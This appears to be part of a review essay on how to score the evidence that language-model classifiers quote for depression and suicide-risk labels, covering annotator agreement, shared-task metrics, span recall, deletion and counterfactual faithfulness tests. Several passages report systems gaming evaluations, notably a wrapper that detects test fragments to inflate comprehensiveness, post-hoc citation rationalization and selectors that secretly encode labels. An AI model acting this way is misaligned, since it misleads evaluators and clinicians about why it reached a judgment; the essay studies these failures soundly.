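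The two students agreed with each other much less than the 2024 annotators did. On 23 posts that both students annotated, their relaxed F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.96 for the earlier annotators. Tseriotou and colleagues attribute the drop to the broader task.

They also scored the students against each other, using the same measures as for the systems. The students' recall was 0.469, or 0.387 after length weighting. The best system, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given one worked example in its prompt, had a recall of 0.64, or 0.50 after weighting. Seven of the 14 teams clearly exceeded the students' recall.

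Tseriotou and colleagues describe agreement between annotators as a reference point or upper bound for systems, so it is odd that half the teams exceeded it. Length accounts for some of this. An annotator had to choose one span, while a system could list several and was more likely to include the annotator's choice. But the best system stayed ahead after length weighting, so there must be other reasons too. The comparison is also rough, because 23 posts is a small sample and the systems were scored on a different set of posts. The results don't show that the systems judge evidence better than the students, because agreement with one trained reader is a weak test of quality when two of them differ this much.

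Kim's entry shows how much the measure can affect the choice of method. Kim compared two ways of finding evidence, both using Gemma 2 9B, a small model, without fine-tuning. In the first, a program split each post into sentences and the model classified each one as adaptive or maladaptive, with the earlier sentences as context. In the second, the model read two sentences at a time and picked out phrases of any length.

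On five of the training timelines, classifying sentences gave an average recall of 0.520, compared with 0.450 for free selection. The advantage came entirely from adaptive evidence, where classifying sentences scored 0.488 and free selection 0.266. Free selection did better on maladaptive evidence, at 0.634 against 0.553. Kim suggests that maladaptive passages are easier to find because they openly mention things like self-harm or worthlessness, while adaptive ones may be as ordinary as a plan to go to the store.

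The overall result is surprising, since about 70% of the annotators' spans were not whole sentences. Kim's explanation is that choosing between two labels is easier for a small model than finding and labelling a phrase at the same time. Scoring by recall probably helped too, because recall does not penalize the unneeded part of a sentence. After length weighting, free selection scored slightly higher, at 0.220 against 0.201. The best weighted score, 0.244, came from a version that first filtered out unimportant sentences.

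### A dataset marked by licensed professionals

Both CLPsych tasks used student annotators. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) had clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals annotate 1,017 social media posts. The professionals highlighted signs of depression and recorded which of 12 symptoms each post contained. Their guidelines required each span to make sense by itself and include any context needed to interpret it, but otherwise be as short as possible.

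Bolegave and Bhattacharya then asked three commercial models whether each post showed signs of depression and had them explain their answers using phrases from the post. They calculated span recall, the share of the experts' phrases that the explanation contained, allowing for small differences in wording. GPT-4.1 scored 0.618 with only an instruction and 0.578 when the prompt also contained worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.464 without examples and 0.454 with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they could score only with examples, reached 0.569. Between 38% and 55% of the experts' phrases were missing from the explanations or reworded too heavily for the matching program to find.

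As in CLPsych, this recall measure does not penalise extra quotes. Bolegave and Bhattacharya noticed that explanations tended to be longer when the prompt had no examples, and suggest this may be why GPT-4.1 captured more of the experts' phrases in that setting.

They call span recall a measure of "faithfulness", but it does not test whether the cited text affected the prediction.

### The 2026 IEEE BigData Cup

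By 2026, CLPsych seems to have moved away from marking spans. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks as identifying a writer's dominant self-states, predicting moments of change and writing summaries. However, the IEEE BigData Cup included evidence phrases in its score that year, and its systems also had to predict the risk level themselves.

Li and colleagues originally proposed scoring phrases by shared tokens, but *Beyond Final-Token Classification* describes a final rule that compares whole phrases. A quoted phrase matches a reference phrase if either contains the other, ignoring capitalization. The longer phrase can have at most three times as many tokens as the shorter, which stops systems from matching a few words by quoting a whole post. Matching is also one-to-one, so a system can't earn credit twice for overlapping quotes of the same passage.

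The next table applies the rule to possible quotes from the invented post, again with "have not slept properly for weeks" as the expert's phrase.

| Quote | Token F1 | Cup rule |
|---|---|---|
| "not slept properly for weeks" | 0.91 | Match |
| "slept properly for weeks" | 0.80 | Match |
| The first two sentences (13 words) | 0.63 | Match |
| "I have not slept" | 0.60 | No match |
| "feels hopeless" | 0.00 | No match |

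"I have not slept" gets no credit, even though it conveys most of what the expert marked, because neither phrase contains the other. "Slept properly for weeks" gets full credit, although it reverses the meaning. Quoting the first two sentences also counts as a full match, even though half of the quote is about the sister.

The Cup's phrase F1 penalizes a system for invented quotes, unlike the token calculation. Of the three phrases in the model's original answer, only the one about sleep matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.50.

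The official score depends heavily on posts with nothing to quote. Feng and colleagues define it as the average score across posts, and 36% of the posts have no reference phrase. If those posts always scored zero, no system could score above 0.64. Feng and colleagues reached 0.787 in cross-validation, so a system must get credit for correctly quoting nothing. If it gets full credit, a program that never quoted anything would score about 0.36.

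This ties the evidence score to the risk prediction, because posts at the lowest level, Indicator, rarely have a reference phrase. Several teams therefore returned no evidence whenever they predicted Indicator. If that prediction is wrong, this rule would delete any valid evidence the system had found. *Beyond Risk Prediction* reports that its final risk model mistakenly labelled 37 posts as Indicator.

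The system in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* selects quotes to fit the official rule. For each post, it lists candidate spans, such as sentences, clauses and short stretches around words related to suicide. Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, rates how well each candidate supports the predicted risk level. A smaller statistical model combines this rating with details such as the span's length and position to estimate the probability that the candidate is a reference phrase. The system keeps candidates with a probability of at least 0.40 and removes duplicates and near neighbours. It returns at most two phrases for Ideation, three for Behavior, two for Attempt and none for Indicator.

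Compared with a simpler version, this raised phrase F1 from 0.749 to 0.761. The system did this by quoting less, averaging 1.01 phrases per post instead of 1.35. Precision rose from 0.724 to 0.772, while recall fell from 0.818 to 0.780. Nearly all the gain came from one of the two groups of test posts, where F1 rose by 0.023, compared with 0.001 in the other. According to the paper, the evidence experiment did not keep development and test data fully separate. The improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks.

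Every phrase this system returns is copied exactly from the post, and most match what annotators marked. The paper still claims only "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness", because the model that predicts the risk level takes the whole post as input and may rely on words the system never quotes.

Feng and colleagues trained their models to imitate annotators and prompted them for "the phrases an annotator would highlight to justify the risk level". Training a 72-billion-parameter model on the risk levels as well as the phrases raised its phrase F1 only from 0.776 to 0.787. A much smaller model that tagged words directly in the text scored 0.704. These scores show how well the models learned the annotators' habits.

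The reference phrases also contain errors. While preparing its data, *Beyond Risk Prediction* found 28 annotations that paraphrased the post or did not match it, and corrected those whose original words could be located. It also removed one annotation that covered an entire post and 23 Indicator posts that had evidence phrases. These cases are few compared with the 1,833 phrases in the data, but a system could quote a post correctly and still lose credit because the annotator had miscopied it.

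### When experts disagree

One objection to this view is that experts do not agree closely enough to set a standard. They may disagree about where a phrase begins and ends, or about which phrase to mark.

Disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends is the lesser problem. It matters little whether an expert included "have" in the phrase about sleep. Relaxed F1, BERTScore and the Cup's containment rule each allow for such differences differently, and guidelines like those of Bolegave and Bhattacharya can reduce them.

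Disagreement about which phrase to mark is harder to deal with. In an example post from Bolegave and Bhattacharya's dataset, someone who can barely function asks how they will ever get any work done. The experts marked five phrases and listed difficulty concentrating or making decisions among the symptoms, but did not mark the question about work. GPT-4.1 quoted that question as a sign of hopelessness. The quote is hard to call wrong, but a measure with a precision term would penalise it.

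Dropping precision, as the CLPsych organisers did in 2025, only partly solves the problem. Suppose two sentences express the same hopelessness equally well, and the annotator marks the first while the system quotes the second. The system no longer loses points for quoting the second, but it still loses recall for leaving out the first. It can avoid this only by quoting both, so the measure encourages longer evidence. A better solution would be for annotators to mark every acceptable phrase and group interchangeable ones, so that a system needs to quote only one from each group. That would take much more of the experts' time, which is already the main expense.

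Defenders of expert agreement can fairly argue that a system need only agree with an annotator about as well as a second annotator does. Applying this standard requires researchers to score people and systems in the same way, and of these evaluations only CLPsych 2025 clearly did so. In 2024, the annotators' 0.96 was a relaxed F1, while the systems' scores were BERTScores. For the Cup, Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.79 on the risk and protective factors but give no figure for the phrases. A phrase F1 of 0.787 could therefore be close to what a second annotator would achieve, or well below it.

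Even perfect agreement with the annotators would not show that the quoted evidence is sufficient to justify the risk level. In the 2024 task, annotators and systems both started with a risk level that other experts had assigned and looked for phrases that supported it. The annotators did not have to decide whether those phrases were enough.

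## The view that the text must support the label

People who put evidential support first want each quote to be a good reason for its label, so exact copying and a relevant topic are not enough. The phrase "feels hopeless" appears word for word in the invented post, and hopelessness is a well-known sign of depression. But the phrase describes the writer's sister, so it gives no reason to call the writer depressed.

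A quote can justify a label only if it concerns the writer and the period that the label covers. The writer must also be asserting it, rather than denying it, imagining it or repeating a song lyric, and it must be strong enough to meet the criterion. A clinician who reads only "depression: yes" and "feels hopeless" would probably assume that the quote meets all these conditions.

### The right person, the right period and enough evidence

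Reference labels, like model output, sometimes attribute someone else's symptom to the writer. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, examined PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 Reddit posts that crowd workers had labelled for depression symptoms. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 of the posts for loss of interest or pleasure. In 18 of them, the writer was describing someone else's symptom. The researchers chose posts on which a classifier had got at least one symptom wrong, so the rate in ordinary posts may differ.

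Developers usually handle this with written rules. In 2023, Bao and colleagues prompted chatbots for information about the writer, "not about anybody else". Under the codebook in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a symptom counts only if the user reports it as their own current or recent experience. Idioms such as "I'm dead", advice to others, and lyrics do not count.

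These rules can differ in what they count as support. The Twitter codebook counts a symptom even if the user blames it on medication. Fu and colleagues have their system record medication, physical illness and life events as possible alternative explanations. The Twitter rule makes sense for a study of which symptoms people mention, since tiredness from a new drug is still tiredness, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether someone is depressed.

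The period matters because the BDI-II and the PHQ-8 both cover the last two weeks, so a post from last year about sleepless nights can't support a score for today. Frequency matters too. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), which presents a collection of generated counselling sessions, explains that a 3 on a PHQ-8 item means "nearly every day". "Not slept properly for weeks" covers the right period and supports a score above 0, but it doesn't give the number of bad nights, so the score could be 1, 2 or 3.

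Sirts used two labels to record the strength of the evidence. A symptom was "mentioned" if the post brought it up without showing its duration or intensity, and "answerable" if the evidence was clear. One user wrote of having no drive to do anything, which counted only as a mention because it did not show that the user had lost interest in anything. Another wrote that they used to escape into YouTube and Reddit for hours and no longer enjoyed even that, which counted as answerable.

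Under this stricter reading, Sirts found that only 27% of the posts the crowd workers had marked as showing loss of interest mentioned it, and only 9% contained clear evidence. Some of the difference may reflect one person's judgment, since there was a single new annotator and loss of interest is hard to define. But a classifier trained on the original labels would learn to classify posts as positive even when Sirts found nothing in them to quote.

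### Silence and denial

The writer of the invented post says they still enjoy their work and doesn't mention their appetite. A classifier that fills in a questionnaire might give 0 for both appetite and loss of interest. It could quote "I still enjoy my work" to support the score for loss of interest, but it has nothing to quote for appetite. The writer may be eating normally, or may have a change in appetite they didn't mention.

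Even the quote about work is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can enjoy their job but have lost interest in friends and hobbies. Xu and colleagues point out that one component of a symptom is enough to show it is present, but ruling it out requires evidence on every component. Someone who says they fall asleep easily may still wake at four or sleep until noon. A "no" for depression as a whole is even harder to support, because the writer would have to rule out many symptoms, and people rarely list the problems they don't have.

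Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, measured how rarely writers deny having a symptom. Three language models read posts from two Reddit collections and marked each of nine depression symptoms as present, absent or unclear. Chen instructed the models to answer "absent" only when there was positive evidence that the writer did not have the symptom, and "unclear" when a post did not mention the symptom. Across the models and collections, "absent" made up between 0.06% and 0.54% of the judgments. Chen also tried a prompt that asked for a quote with every "absent" as well as every "present". For the one model tested, this raised the use of "absent" only from 0.30% to 0.35%, and Chen concludes that the posts contain few denials.

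The way a model rates unmentioned symptoms can change who gets flagged for depression. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, rated 189 interviews with 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule. Telling the models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points for the same interviews.

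Chen's study also shows that a system can miss severe cases when it counts only the symptoms it can find in the text. In one test on posts from mental health forums, the models listed the status of each symptom and then chose a severity level themselves. They missed between 13 and 19 of the 50 severe cases. When Chen applied a fixed rule to the same lists, requiring five present symptoms for "severe", the rule missed between 37 and 44. The rule comes from the diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode and suits an interview in which a clinician asks about every symptom. A post mentions only a few symptoms, so the rule in effect treats the rest as absent.

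### How SREE looks for support

Manduru and Domeniconi designed SREE to distinguish a lack of evidence about a symptom from evidence that the symptom is absent. Earlier systems for the eRisk data searched a user's posts for text similar in meaning to each BDI-II item, then scored all 21 items, giving a 0 to any item for which they found nothing. Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a post supports a score. One of these methods retrieved a message reassuring another person that they were not worthless, because it resembled the BDI-II answer "I do not feel I am worthless".

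In SREE's first step, extraction, the language model Gemma-3-27B reads one post at a time and looks for every BDI-II symptom that the user reports as their own. For each symptom, it returns the item number, the shortest exact phrase that supports it, and a confidence from 0 to 1. The prompt excludes other people's symptoms, advice, quotations and hypothetical statements. SREE drops extracted symptoms with a confidence below 0.70.

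Next, SREE drops any phrase that doesn't match the post after normalisation. This removes invented quotes, but it can't detect a real quote that is about the wrong person.

The third step picks representative spans, since users often repeat themselves. Let V be all the spans found for one user and one symptom, and S the spans selected from it. SREE looks for a small S with a high value of

F(S) = Σ over e in V of the largest R(s) × sim(e, s) for any s in S.

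Here sim(e, s) is how close spans e and s are in meaning. R(s), the relevance of span s, is the average of its similarity to the BDI-II item and to the closest of the item's four answers. F is high when every span in V has a relevant near-equivalent in S. SREE adds one span at a time, always the one that raises F most, and stops when the next would add less than 20% of what the first did. Once S contains "I feel exhausted every day", adding "I am tired all the time" raises F little. On average, SREE cuts seven or eight spans to fewer than two.

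Selecting representative spans matters because the model otherwise gave people higher severity scores for mentioning a symptom more often. When it received all the spans for a symptom, its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the number of spans, even though that number had almost no correlation with the users' real answers (0.02 to 0.03). Selection raised exact agreement with those answers by 1.9 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the year of the data.

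A gate then checks whether the selected spans describe the user's own state. Besides the remark about violent children at the clinic, the extractor had filed "I dont really have any idea what I'm talking about" under worthlessness, though the user was discussing tax. It had also filed "Punished for our sins", from a discussion of theology, under feelings of punishment. All three quotes are verbatim. A check on pronouns would not have caught the tax remark, because it is in the first person and about the user.

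The gate outputs "absent", "uncertain" or "present". If the output is "absent", the score is set to 0. Otherwise, the model assigns a score from 0 to 3. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should prefer "uncertain" when in doubt, so a span can pass the gate without being clear evidence. Adding the gate raised exact agreement by 1.7 points on the 2019 data and 1.0 on the 2021 data, but lowered it by 0.7 on the 2020 data.

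If the extractor finds no span for a symptom, SREE leaves the item unscored, and a clinician could ask about it. The gate treats missing evidence differently. If the remark about the children is the only span for agitation, the gate should reject it, and the user then gets a 0 for agitation, although they have said nothing about their own agitation. If the extractor had skipped the remark, the item would have stayed unscored.

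Manduru and Domeniconi tested the extraction step on 20 users from 2019. They counted a post as relevant if it contained a sentence that annotators had marked as showing a symptom.

| Method | Posts kept per user | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of similar posts | 147 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Adaptive number of similar posts | 123 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Two-stage similarity search | 143 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
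| SREE | 86 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

SREE kept fewer posts and found about as many of the relevant ones. Still, roughly five in six of the posts it kept had no marked sentence. True precision is probably higher for every method, because the annotators judged only sentences that an earlier similarity search had picked out, so an unmarked post may contain good evidence.

SREE found evidence for 78% of the user–symptom pairs in the 2019 data and 64% in 2020 and 2021. On those pairs, its answer exactly matched the user's own 36.1% of the time in 2019, 34.2% in 2020 and 36.3% in 2021, compared with 33.1%, 33.8% and 34.3% for the best earlier method each year. These are small gains on a hard task with four possible answers. At least one earlier method scored higher every year on a measure that gives credit for near misses, so SREE's wrong answers tended to be further off.

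To compare with older work, Manduru and Domeniconi also filled the unscored items with 0. On the 2021 data, exact agreement fell to 30.7%, and SREE put only 20% of users in the right severity band, compared with 56% for the best earlier method. More than two in five of those users had severe depression according to their own answers, so many of the symptoms they never wrote about were probably present.

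Agreement with a questionnaire is only indirect evidence that the quotes support the scores. SREE's prompts check whose symptom a phrase describes, but none restricts phrases to a time period. A phrase from early in a user's history can therefore count towards a score meant to describe two weeks.

### Scoring answers and evidence together

*AnchorSIPS* (Oliveira, Fong and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a model both gives the right answer and cites the right part of an interview. Its 10,000 synthetic interviews follow the Mini-SIPS, a short clinical interview for people who may be at risk of psychosis. The interviewer asks 24 symptom questions and follows up on symptoms the patient confirms, for example by asking how often they happen and how distressing they are. Models fill in a form with these details and an overall decision. They cite conversational turns by number as evidence instead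 of quoting phrases.

A program first writes a hidden case sheet with all the answers, then plans the interview. A language model only puts the patient's replies into words. Because the answers are set before the text is written, the reference evidence doesn't depend on an annotator finding it afterwards.

For item i on the form, let vᵢ be the model's answer and vᵢ* the reference answer. Let Eᵢ be the turns the model cites and Eᵢ* the reference turns. Over n items,

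evidence precision = (1/n) Σ |Eᵢ ∩ Eᵢ*| / max(1, |Eᵢ|)

evidence recall = (1/n) Σ |Eᵢ ∩ Eᵢ*| / max(1, |Eᵢ*|)

grounded correctness = share of items where vᵢ = vᵢ* and Eᵢ shares at least one turn with Eᵢ*

unsupported claim rate = share of items where the model gives an answer and Eᵢ shares no turn with Eᵢ*.

Take an invented patient who sometimes hears whispers:

| Item | Answer | Cited turns | Reference turns | Precision | Recall |
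|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears whispers | Right | 12, 13 | 13 | 1/2 | 1 |
| How often | Right | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| How distressing | Wrong | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on daily life | Right | 18, 19 | 19 | 1/2 | 1 |

Evidence precision is 0.50 and recall is 0.75. The model answers three of the four items correctly, but grounded correctness is 0.50 because the answer about frequency cites the wrong turn. That answer also makes the unsupported claim rate 0.25. The wrong answer about distress doesn't add to this rate, even though the turn it cites can't support it, because the rate depends only on whether the cited and reference turns overlap. A model could also inflate its grounded correctness by citing the whole interview for every item, which would always include a reference turn, so the score needs to appear alongside precision.

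Oliveira and colleagues tested seven models on 200 interviews with a single prompt. The models nearly always recognised which symptoms a patient had confirmed, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 1.000. They did much worse on evidence, as the results for four of them show:

| Model | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Grounded correctness | Unsupported claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.360 | 0.629 | 0.178 | 0.084 |
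| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.495 | 0.778 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.468 | 0.722 | 0.165 | 0.090 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.042 | 0.229 | 0.148 | 0.232 |

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that correct final decisions can overstate how well a model has understood an interview. But the low grounded correctness probably has more than one cause. GPT-5.5 made unsupported claims on only 8.4% of items, so missing the right interview turn can't explain most of its failures. Many items ask for details in free text, and correct answers worded differently may have been marked wrong.

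The reference evidence also lowers precision because it includes only the patient's reply, not the interviewer's question, a rule the prompt left out. Citing both is often reasonable, since a reader who sees only "No." can't tell what the patient denied.

Synthetic interviews are good for testing whether a model can find evidence whose location is known, and for varying how openly patients talk. About a third of these patients are vague, and 14% contradict themselves early on. But the interviewer asks every symptom question, and patients without the symptom always answer exactly "No." Denials are therefore far easier to find than in Reddit posts, which probably helps explain the near-perfect scores for recognising confirmed symptoms. The results can't show how models handle a real patient's half-denial, or a post that never raises the subject. Oliveira and colleagues say that good performance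 would not establish diagnostic validity.

### Who decides how much is enough

Readers can easily see that the sister is not the writer, but whether weeks of bad sleep are enough for a label is a clinical judgment that no blood test or recording can settle. Critics can therefore object that "sufficient evidence" is just another opinion, and that a score for it is no better grounded than one annotator's highlights.

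The AnchorSIPS audit gives some support to this objection. Three reviewers trained in psychosis-risk interviews judged whether short excerpts supported 15 of the reference decisions, rating each decision on six criteria as yes, partly or no. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating only 57% of the time, although the case sheets had fixed the intended answers in advance. The reviewers were least decisive about whether a symptom affected daily life and whether something else could explain it.

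Models differ over the same threshold. When Lin compared pairs of reasonably accurate raters, one rater flagged the person and the other did not for 40% of the people interviewed. Nearly all of this disagreement arose because some raters flagged far more people than others. Among raters of similar accuracy that all had to flag the same number of people, disagreement fell to 18%.

One reply is that many questions about whether a text supports a label don't depend on this threshold. Readers can usually tell whether a post mentions a symptom, whose symptom it is, and whether the writer denies having it. A system can get these wrong however much evidence a clinician would want. Where the threshold does matter, annotators can record degrees of support, as Sirts did, instead of choosing yes or no. Researchers can also compare automated judgments with those of people who haven't seen them, as Xu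 and colleagues do because there is no observable standard.

Clearer rules may also help. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, found that language models struggled to apply consistent criteria for most BDI-II symptoms, even after fine-tuning. They then condensed labelled examples into short guidelines on what counts as evidence for each symptom. Giving the classifier these guidelines produced the best overall results across eight models, with especially large gains on rare symptoms. However, the guidelines come from annotators' labels, so a model that follows them also applies those annotators' standard for how much evidence is enough.

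## The view that quotes must be what decided the prediction

Even a classifier that quotes only good reasons for its labels may have reached those labels in some other way. If it labelled the invented post because of the word "hopeless" but quoted the sleep phrase, readers couldn't tell from its answer that it also flags cheerful posts about a hopeless football team.

On this view, an explanation should identify what the prediction depended on, so that people can learn when a model will go wrong. Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that without such an explanation, nobody can tell whether a model is exploiting a sensitive feature such as gender. A depression classifier that gave women higher scores could quote the same complaints about sleep as one that didn't.

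### Plausibility and faithfulness

Much of the argument comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations may write convincing ones for a classifier regardless of how the classifier makes its predictions.

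Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A clinician deciding whether to contact someone about suicide risk is in much the same position, since a persuasive quote may lead them to trust a label that the model reached for a bad reason.

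Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. People can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, because they wouldn't need one if they already understood the model. The two also oppose scoring explanations against human reference answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. If the classifier labelled the invented post "yes" because of the sister, then "feels hopeless" is the faithful quote. It would alert a clinician to the mistake because it is a bad reason for the label.

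### Deleting the quoted words

If a prediction depended on certain words, removing them should change it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into two scores for *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let x be the text, r the quoted part of it, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to its own predicted label y. Then

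comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone).

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the researcher removes the quotes, so a high value suggests that the model needed them. Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher keeps only the quotes. A low sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because the quotes alone then make the model almost as confident as the full text does. Neither formula uses the reference label, so researchers can also compute both scores for wrong predictions.

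Suppose that the model gives "depression: yes" a probability of 0.80 for the invented post. Without the two matched spans, the post reads "I have. My sister says she. I still enjoy my work." Suppose that the probability is then 0.74, and that it is 0.55 when the model receives only the two spans. These hypothetical figures give

comprehensiveness = 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06

sufficiency = 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

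The model's prediction hardly depended on its quotes. It gives a higher probability to the leftover words, which contain no symptoms, than to the quotes. It may give a high probability to most personal posts. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all three versions "yes". That doesn't show that the quotes were enough to produce the label, because the model might label an empty post "yes" too.

The third phrase, "I feel worthless", can't be tested this way because it isn't in the post and so can't be deleted. A deletion test therefore works only on traceable quotes.

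It is hard to say how large a score should be. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) warns that sufficiency is useful for ranking methods but vague as an absolute value. To provide a point of comparison, DeYoung and colleagues included randomly chosen words as a baseline. The next table gives their results for one classifier of film reviews, with four ways of ranking the words by importance. The deletion scores are averages over several amounts of text, from the top 1% to the top 50% of words.

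| Ranking method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights matched the human highlights best, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more, so the most convincing words evidently differed from the most influential ones. A fair baseline for the invented post would be to delete seven other words and check whether the probability also falls by about 0.06.

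### Why deletion can mislead

People don't write posts like "I have. My sister says she.", so a classifier's training data probably contained no such text. Its output may reflect the strangeness of the text as much as the missing evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the output in such cases depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the model's weights. They suggest adding a second copy of each training text, with the same label but most of the words removed, so that the model is also trained on fragments. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. But it changes how the model is trained, so it can't be used to test a finished model.

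Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the scores may have little to do with how a classifier handles real texts. They put a film review classifier inside a program that detected whether it had received a full review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. The program returned the classifier's usual answer for full reviews and whatever probability would improve the score for the other two. Comprehensiveness for highlights based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although neither the highlights nor the classifier's accuracy on full reviews had changed. For randomly chosen highlights, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Developers are unlikely to cheat this openly, but a model could behave differently on fragments without anyone intending it.

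Redundant evidence causes the opposite error, making a quote that mattered appear irrelevant. If someone says five times that they can't get out of bed, deleting one mention may not change the prediction because the other four remain. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that assesses depression from signals such as voice and visual behavior. Editing one behavioral cue rarely changed the outcome, but editing several together consistently changed it from "depressive" to "normal". Researchers can retrain the model on texts without the quoted evidence, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that retraining cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundancy in the data. Retraining also produces a new model, so the result doesn't apply to the one in use.

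When a model writes the label before the quote, as those of Bao and colleagues did, the quote cannot have caused the label, though the same words in the post could have, because the model had already read them. A deletion test measures only the effect of the words in the post. If deleting the sleep phrase lowers the label's probability, the phrase affected the prediction, but the model may still have quoted it for an unrelated reason.

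*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines "post-rationalization" as citing a source that fits an answer the model would have given anyway. It reports that up to 57% of citations in question answering were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) puts the figure at about one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia.

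### Editing instead of deleting

Counterfactual editing avoids broken text by changing the words while keeping the post readable. A counterfactual is a version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that receives a different label. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write this as

x′ = the text with the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x),

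where f is the classifier and d measures how far the edited text is from the original.

A researcher could change the first sentence of the invented post to "I have slept properly for weeks". If the label becomes "no", the prediction depended on the sleep problem. The researcher could also change who feels hopeless, from "My sister says she feels hopeless" to "I told my sister I feel hopeless". This should raise the predicted probability of depression. If the probability stays the same, the prediction probably doesn't depend on who feels hopeless. Deleting "feels hopeless" could not test for this.

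Writing such edits by hand is slow. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) automated the work with a second language model. The program hides the words that most influence the classifier, and the second model fills the gaps with text that suits a different label. The program varies how much of the text it hides, up to 55%, to find a small edit that changes the prediction. On film reviews, it changed every prediction by altering an average of 17% of the words. The edited reviews were about as fluent as the originals, as measured by a separate language model. Each edit took about 15 seconds.

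An edit that changes 17% of a review may alter several things, and another edit might have changed the prediction just as well. To test a quote, researchers should therefore edit only the quoted words. They also can't assume that a model will choose edits that change its prediction. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the key evidence before editing their own inputs, the edits overlapped more with human highlights but changed the models' predictions less often.

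Tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some input, because an explanation always simplifies. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

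### Showing the classifier only the quotes

Some developers try to make the quotes faithful by design, by giving the classifier nothing else to read. In the select-then-predict design of *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, the selector and the classifier train together, which is difficult and often unstable. Jain and colleagues separated the steps in a method called FRESH:

1. A first model reads whole texts and learns to predict their labels.
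2. Its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words or the best continuous stretch.
3. A new classifier learns to predict the labels from these snippets alone.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the new classifier makes the final prediction without receiving the rest of the text. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. DeYoung and colleagues considered it strong enough to treat such designs as faithful without running deletion tests.

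*Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) describes a similar but coarser method that screens a user's posts for risky ones and then classifies the user from those. This can rule out the other posts' influence on the classifier, but it doesn't show which words in the selected posts mattered.

The guarantee covers only the classifier. The selector still reads everything, and words it leaves out can affect which words it passes on. In an extreme case, the selector could predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. It might pass on "I" whenever it detects depression and "work" whenever it doesn't, and the classifier would soon learn what each word signals. The prediction would then depend on "I", so the quote would be faithful to the classifier, but it wouldn't help a clinician.

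*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of encoding in a system that recognises handwritten digits. The system's classifier identified 96% of digits correctly from a single pixel. The pixel's value contains too little information for that, but the classifier can identify the digit from the pixel's position if the selector chooses a different position for each digit.

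Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition. Let w be the selected words. A selection encodes the label if

P(label | the text contains w, and the selector chose w) ≠ P(label | the text contains w).

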